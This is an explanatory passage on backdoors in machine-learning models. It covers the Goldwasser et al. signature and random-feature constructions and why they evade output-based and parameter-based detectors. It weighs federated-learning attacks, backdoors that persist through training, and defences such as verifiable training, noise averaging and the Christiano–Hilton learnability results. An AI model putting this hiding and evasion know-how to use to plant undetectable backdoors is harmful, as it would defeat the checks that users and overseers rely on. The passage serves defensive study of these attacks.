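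The published proof sets the threshold at 1/2 and assumes that every pixel value is random and uniform between 0 and 1. That is a mistake, because half of all such pictures have an average above 1/2, which is hardly a tiny region. A threshold of 3/4 repairs the proof. For a picture with n pixel values, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

probability of a picture in the backdoor region ≤ e^(−n/8)

For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072 and the limit is about 10⁻¹⁶⁷.

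The repaired result rules out only searches that start from random pictures. A defender who tried a completely white picture or read the network's threshold would find the difference at once. Real photographs also differ from random noise, and one of a snowy field might well have an average above 3/4.

### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves much stronger limits. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

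They give two main constructions, which hide the backdoor from different observers:

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| What the observer can examine | The model's outputs for any inputs it chooses | The outputs, all the parameters and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard to solve |
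| What the attacker must control | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| What a backdoor input reveals | Nothing that helps make another | Enough to backdoor any other input |

The first uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The model treats part of each input as a possible signature and overrides its normal answer if the signature is valid. Digital signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

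This result limits detectors that use only outputs, because without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. BaFFLe's error rates, dissimilarity matrices and the answers to MNTD's queries would therefore be the same for both models. Even a defender who can read the parameters can't find a working trigger, so trigger reconstruction fails too. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't hide the signature checker, and someone who examines the parameters might recognise it.

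In the second construction, even that is impossible. Training starts by drawing the hidden layer's weights at random, and the attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. The attacker otherwise follows the prescribed training method and uses the prescribed data. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar construction for networks with ReLU units assumes that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard.

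### What the attacker needs in federated learning

Neither construction carries over directly to federated learning. The company in the example supplies the finished model, whereas a malicious client supplies one update to a model whose design and starting weights come from the server. The client therefore can't choose the random weights that the second construction needs. It might try to build a signature checker out of existing neurons, but averaging with other clients' updates could damage it. Model replacement would reduce this problem but would require a large update. Goldwasser and colleagues don't study federated learning, so these obstacles make such an attack doubtful but don't prove that it would fail.

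Further training doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. The researchers prove that an attacker can convert any network into a slightly deeper one that produces the same outputs and never changes under ordinary training (gradient descent). In a federation, a fully converted model would be easy to notice because every honest client would return it unchanged. But most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive ordinary training, and the attacker wouldn't need to freeze the rest of the model.

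Goldwasser and colleagues describe two defences that don't depend on detection. In the first, the trainer proves that it ran the agreed method with random numbers it didn't choose. This would block the second construction, but it would be less useful in federated learning, because a client can follow the agreed method on photographs it has mislabelled.

In the second defence, the model classifies several copies of each input with random noise added, and averages the results. This provably cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise, whatever the attacker has done to the model. But a bold patch is a large change, and noise strong enough to hide it could also make ordinary pictures unrecognisable. The method can't help against a semantic backdoor, which uses unaltered inputs, because noisy copies of a picture of a Southwest plane still show a Southwest plane.

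### When a defence is provably possible

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for conditions under which a defender wins a game against an attacker. The attacker must change a function's output on a trigger while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must say whether the input is the trigger. Crucially, the trigger is random, so the attacker can't pick one that is especially easy to hide.

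With unlimited computing time, whether a defence exists depends essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of how complicated a pattern the class can fit. VC dimension also determines whether the class can be learned from a limited number of examples. With limited computing time, any class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend, but the reverse isn't always true. Decision trees of moderate size are easier to defend than to learn.

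The negative result is that, under a cryptographic assumption about scrambling programs, no efficient defence works for the whole class of moderate-size circuits, which includes very complicated programs. So a random trigger makes defence possible for simple functions but not for every function. The defender in this game also has to recognise a trigger when it arrives, so such a defence would protect a model in use but wouldn't determine whether the server should accept it.

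### Known attacks and worst cases

The impossibility results show that some backdoors defeat every efficient detector of a certain kind, but not that the backdoors attackers actually plant are among them. Researchers have repeatedly measured the traces left by pixel patches, striped walls and scaled updates, and a proof about signatures doesn't rule out detecting those traces.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 models are poisoned, 95 by known methods and five by a method that no efficient test can detect. A detector that catches 98% of the known attacks finds 93 of the 100. If it flags no clean models, about 0.07% of the models it accepts are poisoned, compared with 1% before the test. That is a large improvement, but even a perfect detector for the known attacks couldn't reduce the share below 0.05%.

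The five in this example can also change. If the detector blocks every easy attack, attackers have a reason to develop the harder ones, and you can't tell from the detector's record against earlier attacks when these succeed.
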